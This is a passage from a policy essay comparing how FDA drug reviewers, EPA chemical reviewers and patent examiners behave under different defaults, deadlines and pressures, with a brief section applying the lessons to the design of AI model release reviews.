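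The same article describes a second source of caution, a dislike of unknown odds. Viscusi asked 91 state judges to imagine running a drug company that had to choose between two products for medical scans. The old one killed 1 patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was 1 in 150,000, but scientists' estimates ranged from zero to 1 in 50,000. Although the new product was probably safer, 57% of the judges chose the old one, mostly because they expected it to bring fewer lawsuits. A reviewer with the same worry would be wary of novel products under either default.

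Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that uncertainty can be a reason to try a drug. Suppose an old treatment works half the time, and a new one might have any success rate from 0 to 100%, all equally likely. A patient who needs treatment twice can expect one success from the old treatment. The new one also has a 50% chance of working the first time. If it works, its estimated success rate rises to 67%, and the patient uses it again. If it fails, the patient goes back to the old one. This strategy yields about 1.08 successes on average. The new treatment is the better choice even if any failure is fatal, because patients who survive it once are more likely to survive it again. About 33% would survive both rounds, compared with 25% on the old treatment.

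Several of the critics want to change the law. Kazman would let doctors prescribe drugs that the FDA had not approved, provided the label said they were unapproved. In the Hoover Institution article, Miller proposes that private bodies do most of the reviewing. Drug companies would pay these bodies, which would compete for their business and so have a new reason to please applicants. Peltzman favoured repealing the amendments, while Wardell wanted to keep regulation but release drugs earlier and monitor them more closely. The other side also had commitments; according to Seidman, Nelson's staff saw the 1973 hearings as a chance to refute the critics.

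These commitments are a reason to be careful with anecdotes, though they don't make the counts of new drugs wrong. Miller's story of the supervisor who refused to sign for a new form of insulin has a less familiar ending, in which Miller persuaded the supervisor's boss to sign while the supervisor was on holiday. Both officials worked under the same approval rule, but only one let the fear of blame decide. Seidman describes another official, who had the power to block heart drugs and under whom the FDA approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972. Colleagues attributed this to the official's distrust of drug companies and belief that there were already enough drugs on the market. An official with those convictions might have blocked drugs just as freely under a veto rule.

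### Caution as protection of a reputation

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who built the model of product submissions with Ting, interprets the FDA's caution more favourably. In his history of the agency, *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that its power depends on its standing with doctors, scientists, companies, patients and politicians. Approving a drug puts that standing at risk, and withdrawing the drug later does not fully restore it. Officials therefore have reason to wait for more evidence even when the existing evidence favours approval.

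The public also benefits from this reputation. Seidman explains that doctors can't test medicines themselves and rely heavily on what manufacturers tell them. In Latin America, where rules were looser, the same companies made broader claims for their drugs and gave less information about hazards. If doctors can trust an approval, they can prescribe a good new drug without waiting years to see how it affects other doctors' patients.

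A reviewer who considers only the drug under review will leave this benefit out. In the earlier example, with $100 million of possible harm and $5 million lost to a wrongful hold, the best release threshold was just under 5%. If the product were a drug and a disaster also made doctors avoid other good drugs, at a further cost of $100 million, the best threshold would fall to about 2.4%. A critic who ignored that second cost would call a reviewer using the lower threshold too cautious.

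Peltzman's results offer some evidence against this view. If the 1962 rules had made new drugs more trustworthy, doctors should have been more willing to prescribe them, but Peltzman found that initial demand for new drugs was lower after 1962. He attributed this to limits on what companies could say about their products. But Lebergott's point about thalidomide applies here too, because doctors who had just lived through the scandal might have prescribed even fewer new drugs without stricter approval.

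Carpenter's account also doesn't show that the FDA chose the right amount of caution. An agency's reputation depends on the mistakes that people notice. If they hear about harmful drugs but not about harmful delays, officials who protect the agency's reputation will behave much like officials who protect their careers. The default matters whichever they are protecting. A drug that went on sale because sixty days had passed had a weaker endorsement from the FDA than one the agency had approved. Its failure should therefore have done less damage to the agency's reputation, but doctors could also infer less about its safety from the fact that it was on sale.

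## FDA decisions once delay also carried a penalty

The FDA has kept the approval rule that Congress gave it in 1962, but since the late 1980s patients and drug companies have penalized the agency more for delay. In the threshold formula, the blame for a wrongful hold rose while the default stayed the same. The FDA's record since then shows how much penalties alone affect a reviewer's caution.

### Patients who organised and companies that paid

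Unlike most victims of the drug lag, many AIDS patients knew which drugs they were waiting for. Officials reviewing AIDS drugs could see some of the people waiting for those drugs in October 1988, when members of the AIDS group ACT UP blockaded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland to demand faster access to experimental treatments.

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 gave drug companies their own leverage over the FDA. Companies began to pay fees that the agency could spend on reviewers, and in return it promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. The deadline was 12 months for a standard drug and six for a "priority" drug, one that appeared to be a real advance on existing treatments. Congress cut the standard deadline to ten months in 1997. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised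 Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

Under the 1938 law, a drug could go on sale if the FDA didn't act within sixty days. When a user-fee deadline passes, the drug still stays off the market, but the FDA has broken a promise, so delay is no longer comfortable for the agency. A reviewer who isn't ready to approve can meet the deadline by turning the application down, which sends the work back to the company.

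The deadlines also made delay the more conspicuous error for a reviewer whose decision was due soon. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) argues that anyone can observe a missed deadline and that the loss of fees would follow quickly. The damage from a poor approval is uncertain and may take years to appear.

The FDA may have worried more about criticism than about money. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who traced the agency's caution to its reputation, told Harvard Magazine in *Prescription for Error?* that missing any single deadline mostly brings criticism. Investors, financial analysts and patient groups comment as the date approaches.

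### The rush before the deadline

The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But the fees had also paid for many more reviewers. Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, note that staff numbers nearly doubled between 1988 and 2002, and they consider it almost impossible to separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the hiring.

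The timing of approvals within each review is better evidence. Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of the review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still waiting for a decision. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped about twelvefold.

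Standard drugs followed a similar pattern. Before 1993, approvals did not cluster around the tenth or twelfth month. From 1993 to 1997 they clustered in the twelfth. After Congress shortened the deadline, they clustered in the tenth, although the drop just after that month was no longer statistically significant. Extra staff could speed up every review, but they probably would not produce a peak that moved with the deadline.

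The data exclude drugs the FDA rejected, so they can't show whether rejections also piled up. If they did, the deadline may have forced reviewers to decide without making them more lenient.

### Did the hurried approvals do more harm?

In March 2008, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. They counted a drug as having a severe problem if it left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that July, which KFF Health News summarised:

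| Drugs approved 1993–2005 | Severe problems, original figures | Severe problems, corrected figures |
|---|---|---|
| Near a deadline (88 drugs) | 14% | 15% |
| At other times (226 drugs) | 3% | 5% |

Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings but said that the FDA's own records had missed many too. The corrected percentages amount to only about 13 drugs in the top row and 11 in the bottom, so a few missing warnings matter a good deal.

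The 2012 article returned to the question with 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm arises in the final stage of a review, when officials settle the label's warnings and plan how to manage a drug's risks. If they are right, some of these drugs deserved approval but needed a better label.

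The FDA was not persuaded. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and FDA economist Clark Nardinelli replied that the 2012 data still contained clear errors and that the analysis omitted obvious alternative explanations. With cleaned data and additional controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link between the time limits and later safety problems.

One alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longer and so tend to reach the deadline. Carpenter's team had anticipated something like this and found that drugs approved just before the deadline were no more likely than others to be the first of their kind or to have needed outside advisers. Still, both sides were defending earlier work, and their disagreement depends on a small number of drugs. The extra harm is plausible but not settled, though the bunching of approvals is well established.

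### Why a slightly larger penalty can do much more damage

Carpenter and Grimmer modeled why deadlines might lead to wrongful releases. In their model, a regulator watches evidence about a product accumulate. Some of it arrives steadily, such as patients' blood pressure readings, and some comes as sudden bad news, such as a case of liver failure. The regulator approves the product once its overall estimate of the product's value rises above a threshold. The threshold falls slowly over time because the regulator learns less from each further month of evidence.

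Suppose the regulator gets a bonus for approving the product by a set date. Losing the bonus is a penalty for delay, so the regulator lowers the bar for evidence until the deadline passes, then abruptly raises it again. Some products that would have cleared the higher bar later now clear the lower one in time. Others clear it only because of a lucky run of evidence and would never have cleared the higher bar. No products are approved just after the deadline, because the evidence needs time to reach the higher bar.

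A simplified example shows why errors can grow faster than the bonus. Suppose bad products' evidence scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the bar for approval is 3. About 0.1% of bad products pass. A bonus that lowers the bar to 2 lets through 2.3%, and one twice as large, which lowers it to 1, lets through 16%. Doubling the bonus multiplies the extra errors by about seven. Once most bad products are passing, a larger bonus adds few more errors.

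The paper's simulations show the same pattern. Errors barely change when the bonus is small, climb steeply as it goes from 11 to 13 on the model's scale, and then level off. A legislature could therefore try a mild penalty, see no harm, strengthen it a little and get far more wrongful releases than it expected. The model also predicts that a deadline can make approval times less predictable, because reviewers rush some products through before it and the rest wait much longer.

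The prediction rests on the questionable assumption that only an approval earns the bonus, whereas the FDA can meet its real deadlines by refusing. A reviewer who finds refusal easy has no reason to lower the standard for approval. But if patients and investors protest at a refusal as loudly as at a delay, approval may be the only way to meet the deadline without protest. Deadlines and organised applicants are probably more dangerous together than either is alone. A government could set a deadline to stop AI reviewers from delaying decisions, but it would have to make a timely refusal as acceptable as a timely approval.

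### Lives gained and lost through speed

Deadlines may do more good than harm even if they cause some wrongful releases. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to measure both the good and the harm in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*. They used drug sales to estimate that earlier access was worth a total of $14–31 billion to companies and consumers, equivalent to 140,000–310,000 years of life.

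To estimate the losses, they counted every drug that companies submitted during the first two periods of the user-fee law and that was later withdrawn for safety reasons. They assumed that the law caused all of these withdrawals and that the drugs had helped nobody. This gave a loss of about 56,000 life-years, which they call an extreme upper bound. Even their lowest estimate of the gain is two and a half times as large.

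The gains in life-years are less certain than they sound because they were converted from dollars, not measured in patients who lived longer. Critics of the drug-lag studies had already pointed out that sales are a doubtful guide to a drug's medical value. The upper bound also covers only withdrawn drugs. It excludes injuries from drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning, which is one of the main outcomes in Carpenter's studies. The estimate is for the whole law, including the extra reviewers, so an organisation that set deadlines without hiring anyone should not expect the same result.

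Evidence on whether faster drug reviews lead to more injuries is mixed. Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do faster food and drug administration drug reviews adversely affect patient safety?*, found no association between the length of a drug's review and the drug's number of serious adverse events, after allowing for other differences between drugs. *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes another study that did find a link, but adds that the extra risk must be weighed against the drugs' benefits.

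Grabowski and Wang's finding doesn't directly contradict Carpenter's. They asked whether shorter reviews were more dangerous, while Carpenter asked about approvals made under time pressure, which can occur even at the end of a ten-month review. Grabowski and Wang also adjusted for black-box warnings. If hurried approvals lead to injuries and the injuries lead to warnings, that adjustment could hide part of the effect of hurrying.

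Grabowski and Wang also found that drugs that reached the United States sooner after their first launch abroad had more serious adverse events, likely because American doctors had less foreign experience to learn from. While the FDA lagged behind Britain, British patients were in effect testing drugs for American patients, a benefit that disappears when the slower country speeds up. Since trials are often too small to reveal rare injuries, Grabowski and Wang recommend monitoring drugs more closely after approval.

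### How strict should the FDA be?

None of these studies establishes how much caution would be right. To estimate this, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated how often a trial should be allowed to pass a drug that doesn't work, for each of 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. The usual limit is 2.5%, whatever the disease.

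The method resembles the calculation of the ideal reviewer who cares only about outcomes. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain it in detail in a working paper of the same title. They assume that the drug has an even chance of working before the trial. Approving a useless drug exposes each patient to side effects, a harm they rate at 0.07 on a scale where 0 is perfect health and 1 is death. Rejecting an effective drug leaves each patient with the disease, so they measure that harm by the disease's severity, which they estimate from deaths and disability under existing treatments. A larger trial makes both errors rarer, but it delays a good drug for everyone and exposes more volunteers to a bad one.

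Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, and approving a useless drug has a harm of 0.07, so rejecting an effective drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. Approval is therefore worthwhile as long as the drug is no more than 91% likely to be useless. At that limit, the expected benefit of 0.09 × 0.71 equals the expected harm of 0.91 × 0.07, at about 0.064. Prostate cancer has a severity of only 0.05, partly because good treatments exist, so approving a useless drug is the worse error and the limit falls to 42%.

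The table's first three rows come from the working paper. The last two use its formulas to calculate the release threshold, which here is the highest probability that a drug is useless at which it still gets approved.

| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of patients in each half of the trial | 1,027 | 2,414 |
| Useless drugs that pass under the best rule | 27.9% | 1.2% |
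| Effective drugs that fail under the best rule | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Best release threshold | 91% | 42% |
| Release threshold if the same trial uses the 2.5% limit | 18% | 71% |

The 2.5% limit is therefore much too cautious for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. The limit should be looser than 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases and stricter for the other five, which include diabetes and breast cancer. The list contains only leading causes of death, so it can't show that the FDA is too cautious in general.

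The best limit for HIV/AIDS comes out at 2.8%, close to the usual one, because effective treatments had made the disease far less deadly by 2010. Without a good treatment, its severity would have been much higher and the best limit much looser, so by this standard the protesters of 1988 had a strong case.

The exact figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If a drug for pancreatic cancer has a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the best limit rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. The calculations also treat side effects as equally harmful for every drug and assume that every useless drug has them. Severity is an average, so a man with advanced prostate cancer might reasonably want a looser limit than the one in the table. The 2019 version by Isakov and colleagues gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer, so the limit is still much higher for pancreatic cancer.

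The statistical limit is also only part of how the FDA decides. For serious diseases, the agency can accept weaker kinds of evidence, such as a change in a laboratory measurement instead of longer survival. More than one in ten new drugs since 1992 were approved this way, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022. Over half of the products it counted used at least one special designation or faster route. But Montazerhodjat and Lo found nothing in the FDA's published descriptions of its faster routes to suggest that the 2.5% limit changes with disease severity.

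The FDA could choose better starting odds than 50/50, since it sees confidential results from every company. In 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which can combine a new trial's results with earlier evidence. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that this flexibility requires companies to do more to evaluate a trial's design before it starts.

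### Which patients can complain

There is little reason to expect patients to press the FDA hardest where it is too cautious, so their pressure may not correct the agency's mistakes. About 3.7 million Americans were living with prostate cancer in 2010 and 3.9 million with breast cancer, compared with roughly 23,000 with pancreatic cancer. Only about 1% of patients with final-stage pancreatic cancer survive for five years. Large groups of people who live with a disease for decades can found charities, lobby Congress and attend hearings. If the FDA followed the complaints, it might become more lenient about prostate and breast cancer, where the calculation supports strictness, and stay cautious about pancreatic cancer. AIDS in the 1980s was unusual because it was deadly and its patients were well organised.

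Two drugs can face very different release thresholds under the same approval rule, depending on who is waiting for them and whether anyone hears from those people. As a partial remedy, Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest an advisory board on which patient groups, perhaps alongside doctors, drug executives and regulators, would put numbers on the harm from each kind of error. The FDA would treat those numbers as advice and make the final decision itself, so that it would be harder for any one group to shift the threshold in its own favour.

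## Chemical and patent reviewers under different defaults

In 2016, Congress changed the default for new industrial chemicals much as it had for drugs in 1962. Patent examiners' default has stayed the same, but the time they get per application has varied, so their decisions can show how time pressure affects reviewers who have little reason to fear blame.

### From a ninety-day clock to a required finding

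Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, a company planning to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before starting production. This was a veto rule, so the company could go ahead if EPA did nothing in that time. The Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) explains that EPA had discretion over its reviews and screened the notices for the chemicals most likely to be risky.

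EPA made a formal risk determination for about 20% of chemicals and "dropped" the other 80%, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the agency's chemicals office under President Biden, testified at the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft* (2026) that EPA sometimes dropped a chemical because it was reasonably confident the chemical was safe, and sometimes because it ran out of time. She did not say how often each happened.

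The 2016 amendments kept the 90 days but reversed what happens when they end. A company must now wait for EPA to make a finding, however long that takes. If EPA finds that the chemical is "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk, production can start. If EPA finds a possible risk, or has too little information to judge, it restricts the chemical or keeps it off the market until the company does more tests. The burden of proof therefore changed along with the default, as it did for drugs.

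The new rule took effect the day the President signed it. EPA's *Day 90 Report* (2016) notes that several hundred chemicals were then at various stages of review. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, counts 337 notices whose reviews had to restart.

### How many chemicals EPA restricted

Companies filed 40,151 notices of the main type between 1979 and June 2016. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* lists 1,729 orders restricting a chemical, 1,557 rules on new uses that followed a review, and 2,082 notices that companies withdrew because EPA was about to act. Together these cover at most about 13% of the notices, since some chemicals may appear in more than one category.

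Between the amendments and April 2025, EPA completed 2,267 reviews. It allowed 34% of the chemicals without restrictions and 44% with them, and companies withdrew another 21%. EPA kept only 23 chemicals, or 1%, off the market outright.

On these figures, the share that EPA restricted or stopped, or that companies withdrew, rose from 13% to 66%. But EPA had become stricter before the default changed. In fiscal years 2013 to 2015, the same three categories made up about 35% of the notices filed. That percentage is rough because a rule can follow a notice from an earlier year. The later withdrawals include those made for any reason, so that category isn't quite the same.

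The yearly figures since 2016 give more reason to doubt that the default explains strictness. The table, calculated from EPA's data, leaves out the faster exemption process for chemicals made in small amounts.

| Fiscal year | Notices received | Reviews completed | Allowed without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 485 | 16% |
| 2018 | 413 | 262 | 16% |
| 2019 | 202 | 402 | 66% |
| 2020 | 194 | 319 | 55% |
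| 2021 | 237 | 184 | 43% |
| 2022 | 229 | 147 | 23% |
| 2023 | 200 | 145 | 14% |
| 2024 | 192 | 216 | 19% |

The default was the same in every row, but the share allowed without restrictions quadrupled and then fell back. Part of this change may come from labeling, because EPA can call a chemical "not likely" to be risky and still issue a rule limiting new uses of it. The rest presumably reflects how successive officials read the law, and perhaps which chemicals companies submitted.

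Outright refusals stayed rare. Ten of the 23 refusals came in fiscal year 2024, and a federal appeals court threw out nine of those. Companies were far more likely to get conditional approval or to wait for a decision.

### Why the reviews run late

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) that EPA typically met the 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time for reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) reports that more than nine in ten notices pending in May 2026 were past the deadline, and that about 300 had been waiting for over a year.

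Under both laws, EPA has had more files than it could review in the time available, like the reviewer with fifty files and enough hours for thirty. The default determines what happens to the unfinished files, but it doesn't explain why there are so many.

EPA's own explanation is that the amendments multiplied its work by about five, since it must now make a finding on every notice instead of one in five. That is right for each notice, but companies now file far fewer notices, about 210 a year in fiscal years 2019 to 2024 compared with about 660 a year in 2013 to 2015. A fifth of 660 is 132, so the number of findings EPA has to make each year has risen by about 60%. The workload was heavier in fiscal years 2017 and 2018, when companies filed about twice as many notices a year as they did later and EPA also had to finish the 337 restarted reviews.

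The number of notices halved in fiscal year 2019, just after EPA set a fee of $16,000 for most companies. Manufacturers also blame slow and unpredictable reviews for the drop. Some of the chemicals that nobody submitted would probably have been useful, like Huber's untested pesticide.

Staffing matters too, though larger budgets have not reliably produced more decisions. The budget for EPA's chemical reviews, which also covers chemicals already in use, rose from an average of $59.7 million in 2016–22 to $96.4 million in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. But Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that works for chemical companies, counted 135 completed cases in fiscal year 2025, down from 165 the year before. Freedhoff told the Senate in March 2026 that about a quarter of EPA's staff had left within a year.

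Auditors and officials disagree about how much of the delay is due to staffing. Borst (2025), in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*, reports that EPA pointed to shortages of staff and money, while GAO faulted the lack of a standardised review process. Both explanations get some support from cases in which EPA sped up without any change in the law. In spring 2025, EPA gave 79 overdue requests for the small-volume exemption to a dedicated team, which assessed them all in two months. According to Freedhoff, EPA under Biden prioritised chemicals for making semiconductors and standardised their reviews, which then took about a third as long as others. Neither case shows whether other files waited longer as a result.

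About a third of the notices pending in April 2025 were also waiting for the company to send information or sign an order that would let it start production under restrictions. An outsider who saw only the length of the queue would blame the reviewer for all of the delay.

### How sure EPA wants to be

The remaining possible explanation is the legal test. Richard Engler, a former EPA official who spoke for an industry coalition at the Senate hearing, said that EPA clears a chemical without restrictions only if it is about 99% confident that the chemical will pose no unreasonable risk. In the terms used earlier, that is a release threshold of 1%. Engler also said that EPA had restricted 85–90% of new chemicals across four administrations. EPA's figures for 2023 and 2024 are close to that if withdrawn notices are left out, but those for 2019 and 2020 are not.

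A drafter of the 2016 law might reply that a 1% threshold isn't excessively cautious, because the usual alternative to unrestricted approval is a set of restrictions, such as making factory workers wear gloves, which costs much less than a ban. Engler argued that restrictions also put customers off, so some companies now sell their new products only abroad.

None of this establishes that fear of blame made EPA strict, but its approvals do expose it to blame. In August 2026, two campaign groups sued over a pair of semiconductor chemicals that EPA had allowed under signed orders, and they asked the court to review those orders. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) quotes their lawyers as saying that EPA had approved the chemicals despite identifying risks that included cancer and "even sudden death". If a deadline had passed under the old law instead, the groups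 would have had no such order to challenge.

Both houses of Congress considered changes in early 2026. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's draft bill, *To amend the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), would keep the required finding but let EPA restrict a chemical on grounds of risk only if harm was "more likely than not". Senator Alex Padilla objected that similar wording in a Senate draft would prevent EPA from acting on a chemical with a 45% chance of causing cancer in pregnant women. The House draft would also require the head of EPA to explain each missed deadline personally, in writing, which would increase the blame for a wrongful hold but leave the default unchanged.

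Padilla and Freedhoff feared that the Senate draft would let chemicals onto the market when EPA ran out of time, as the 1976 law did. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* disputes this, finding that the draft would allow it only in one special pathway for limited uses. Congress then postponed the amendments as the midterm elections approached. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that Congress extended EPA's power to charge fees only until December 11, 2026. The 2016 approval rule therefore remains in force, and most of the review queue remains.

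### Patent examiners with less time

An EPA reviewer who is short of time can leave a file open, but examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office can't do so for long because the office judges them partly by how many applications they finish.

Patent law also gives examiners a default, which is to grant the patent. An inventor is "entitled to a patent unless" the invention fails a legal test, for example because someone has already published it or it would have been obvious to an expert. The examiner has to find grounds for refusal, and has no basis to refuse if a search turns up nothing. This is an approval rule, since nobody gets a patent until an examiner allows it, but the burden of proof is on the examiner, as it usually is under a veto rule.

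An invented example shows the effect of this when time is short. Suppose that 40 of every 100 applications are invalid, and that each hour of searching has a 10% chance of finding the document that proves it. After 20 hours, an examiner will have missed about 5 of the 40 and will grant 65 patents. After 10 hours, the examiner will have missed about 14 and will grant 74. All nine extra patents are mistakes, because the valid applications are granted either way.

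Frakes and Wasserman (2017) tested this prediction in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* Examiners had about 19 hours per application on average. Each promotion cut an examiner's allowance by roughly 10–15%, so a senior examiner got about half as long as a junior one for the same sort of application.

Frakes and Wasserman used data on more than a million applications to follow the same patent examiners through successive promotions, because a comparison of senior examiners with junior ones might only show that lenient people are more likely to stay in the job. They also separated the effect of a promotion from that of years of experience. Examiners granted more patents as promotions reduced their time for each application. The grant rate rose by more than ten percentage points between the junior and senior grades. Examiners also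 cited fewer earlier documents and made fewer refusals for obviousness, which take a long time to argue.

The extra patents might still have been deserved if junior examiners were too strict. To check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan. The extra patents that hurried American examiners granted were less likely to be approved there, which suggests that many should not have been granted.

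Besides changing how much time examiners have, promotions raise their pay, and at the upper grades examiners can sign decisions without a colleague's approval, which might make them bolder. But grant rates also rose after promotions at lower grades, which don't bring that authority, so time is the more likely cause.

It is harder to say whether hurried examiners fail to find the evidence or stop looking for it. A refused applicant can amend the application and come back, so granting it is often the quickest way to close the file. Either way, these examiners defer to the applicant even if they fear no one's anger. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts similar deference from a superior who has learned nothing about a proposal, but that superior defers partly because of shared interests, while the examiners defer because of the burden of proof.

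Some deference of this kind may be sensible. Lemley argued in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001) that most patents never matter to anyone, so it is cheaper to examine them lightly and let courts closely examine the few that people dispute. Frakes and Wasserman replied in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019) that giving examiners more time per application would save more in later legal costs than it would add in examiners' pay.

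### A short window for an AI model

A developer that gives its reviewer one week with a new model, and requires proof of danger before stopping a launch, has a process much like patent examination. If it cuts the week to three days, the reviewer will probably find fewer problems and let more through. Management might take the shorter list of problems as a sign that its models are getting safer.

If management has to show that the model is safe, a shortage of time should cause delay instead, as at EPA. AI developers are unlikely to tolerate year-long waits while rivals release new models every few months. Chemical manufacturers have lobbied against their queue for a decade without getting the old default back, but they were trying to change a federal law, whereas a chief executive may be able to change a company's internal rule in an afternoon.

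At the hearing, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse raised another weakness of a fixed window with automatic release, which is that an applicant can answer questions slowly until the window closes. A veto rule for AI could stop the clock while the reviewer waits for the developer to answer. The developer would then have a reason to reply quickly, but it would also accuse the reviewer of asking questions to stall.

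Like EPA, AI reviewers would probably prefer conditions to refusals, since a reviewer who can ask for a limited preview or tighter safeguards rarely has to choose between outright approval and refusal. Conditions work less well for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't enforce them afterwards.

AI release review differs greatly from patent and chemical review in its stakes and volume. A court can cancel a bad patent, and the harm until then is mostly financial. Most chemical injuries appear slowly and are hard to trace to one decision, whereas an AI model might do serious damage within days. Patent examiners also decide so many cases that researchers can detect a shift of a few percentage points in their leniency. An AI reviewer may see only a handful of major models a year. That makes a long queue less likely, but a reviewer could become steadily more lenient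 for years before anyone could tell from the results.

Patent examiners and EPA scientists also work for the government, so an applicant who dislikes a decision can't fire them or withhold their bonuses. A reviewer inside an AI company may have both too little time and an employer who wants to launch. The patent data measure only the effect of having too little time.

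## Surveys and case histories of reviewers under pressure from above

Many reviewers answer to someone who wants a particular decision. Surveys of drug reviewers and aircraft certifiers give some idea of how common this pressure is, and official inquiries into disasters describe how it works.

### Pressure on drug reviewers

In late 2002, the inspector general of the US health department invited the FDA's drug reviewers, from junior scientists to division heads, to answer an anonymous online survey. Of about 846 eligible reviewers, 401 (47%) replied. *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2003) reports that 18% of respondents had felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend approval, despite reservations about its safety, efficacy or quality.

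The share of all FDA reviewers who had felt such pressure could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the people who didn't reply to the survey had felt it, to 61%, if all of them had. The inspector general's staff thought that some reviewers might not have replied because they doubted that the survey was anonymous. But people with a grievance had more reason to reply.

PEER, an association of public employees, quotes the survey question in its *FDA Scientist Survey Summary* as whether reviewers "have been pressured", with no time limit. Someone who had felt pressure once in twenty years therefore counted the same as someone who felt it every month. The published results also give no figure for pressure to refuse a drug, so they can't show that reviewers were pressured mainly to approve drugs.

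Official files would have shown little of this. The inspector general's staff read the files on all 15 new compounds that the FDA's drug centre approved in fiscal year 2001 and found one documented disagreement. In an earlier internal survey of 188 randomly chosen reviewers, with a 72% response rate, a third of those who replied did not feel comfortable expressing a differing opinion. The inspector general suggested that reviewers might keep quiet for fear of slowing down the review, so a file with no recorded disagreement is weak evidence that the reviewers agreed.

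An earlier survey asked about both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. For *FDA Medical Officers Report Lower Standards Permit Dangerous Drug Approvals*, Lurie and Wolfe sent a questionnaire in autumn 1998 to 172 medical officers, the doctors who lead the review of each new drug. Fifty-three replied (31%). Nineteen named a total of 27 drugs they had reviewed in the past three years that they thought the FDA should not have approved. Only five thought the FDA had wrongly refused drugs they had reviewed, six in all.

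Lurie and Wolfe worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wanted stricter approval, and doctors who shared that aim may have been the most likely to reply. Lurie and Wolfe argue that non-response can only have made their counts too low. That is true of the 27 wrongful releases, but the ratio of 27 to 6 could still be misleading if doctors who worried about wrongful holds didn't reply.

Even with a perfect response rate, the survey could not have shown whether the medical officers or the senior officials were right. Medical officers disagreed with many approvals and few refusals, but they would also have done so if they were themselves too cautious, perhaps because they feared blame. The results suggest only that senior officials were more willing to approve drugs than the doctors who reviewed them.

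Thirteen officers said that a supervisor had asked them to change their opinion, on 18 occasions in total. Nine of the 13 said which way, and for seven it was towards approval. Eight officers said they had been told not to present their own opinion or data to a panel of outside advisers when this might have made approval less likely. But several others reported no pressure, and one valued the job because decisions there were "strictly scientific".

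One officer said superiors made the requests to avoid blame. They could overrule a reviewer in writing, but they preferred to change the reviewer's mind so that they would not have to "take the heat if something goes wrong". Another officer reported that an office director had overruled them because the drug company would otherwise complain to Congress. In Prendergast's model, officials likewise give way to the side that can complain.

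The survey also suggests that an approval rule can weaken without any change in the law. Every drug still needed FDA approval, but one medical officer wrote that the default "appears to be 'yes'". Another complained that reviewers now had to prove a drug dangerous, when companies had once had to prove it safe.

### Aircraft certifiers on the manufacturer's payroll

Boeing's certifiers are closer to an AI company's safety staff, because the company that wants approval employs them. Under an approval rule, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees check Boeing's designs and approve them on the agency's behalf.

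Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, during the 737 MAX's certification. The House Transportation Committee obtained the results from a whistleblower. In its investigation of the aircraft, it reports that over 520 people took part and 39% perceived undue pressure. Four-fifths of those, or about 31% of all respondents, had encountered it more than once. The committee gives no response rate. DeFazio and Larsen, two of its leading members, add that 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported undue pressure.

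Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report it. The two figures are compatible, since people can know the procedure and still be afraid to use it.

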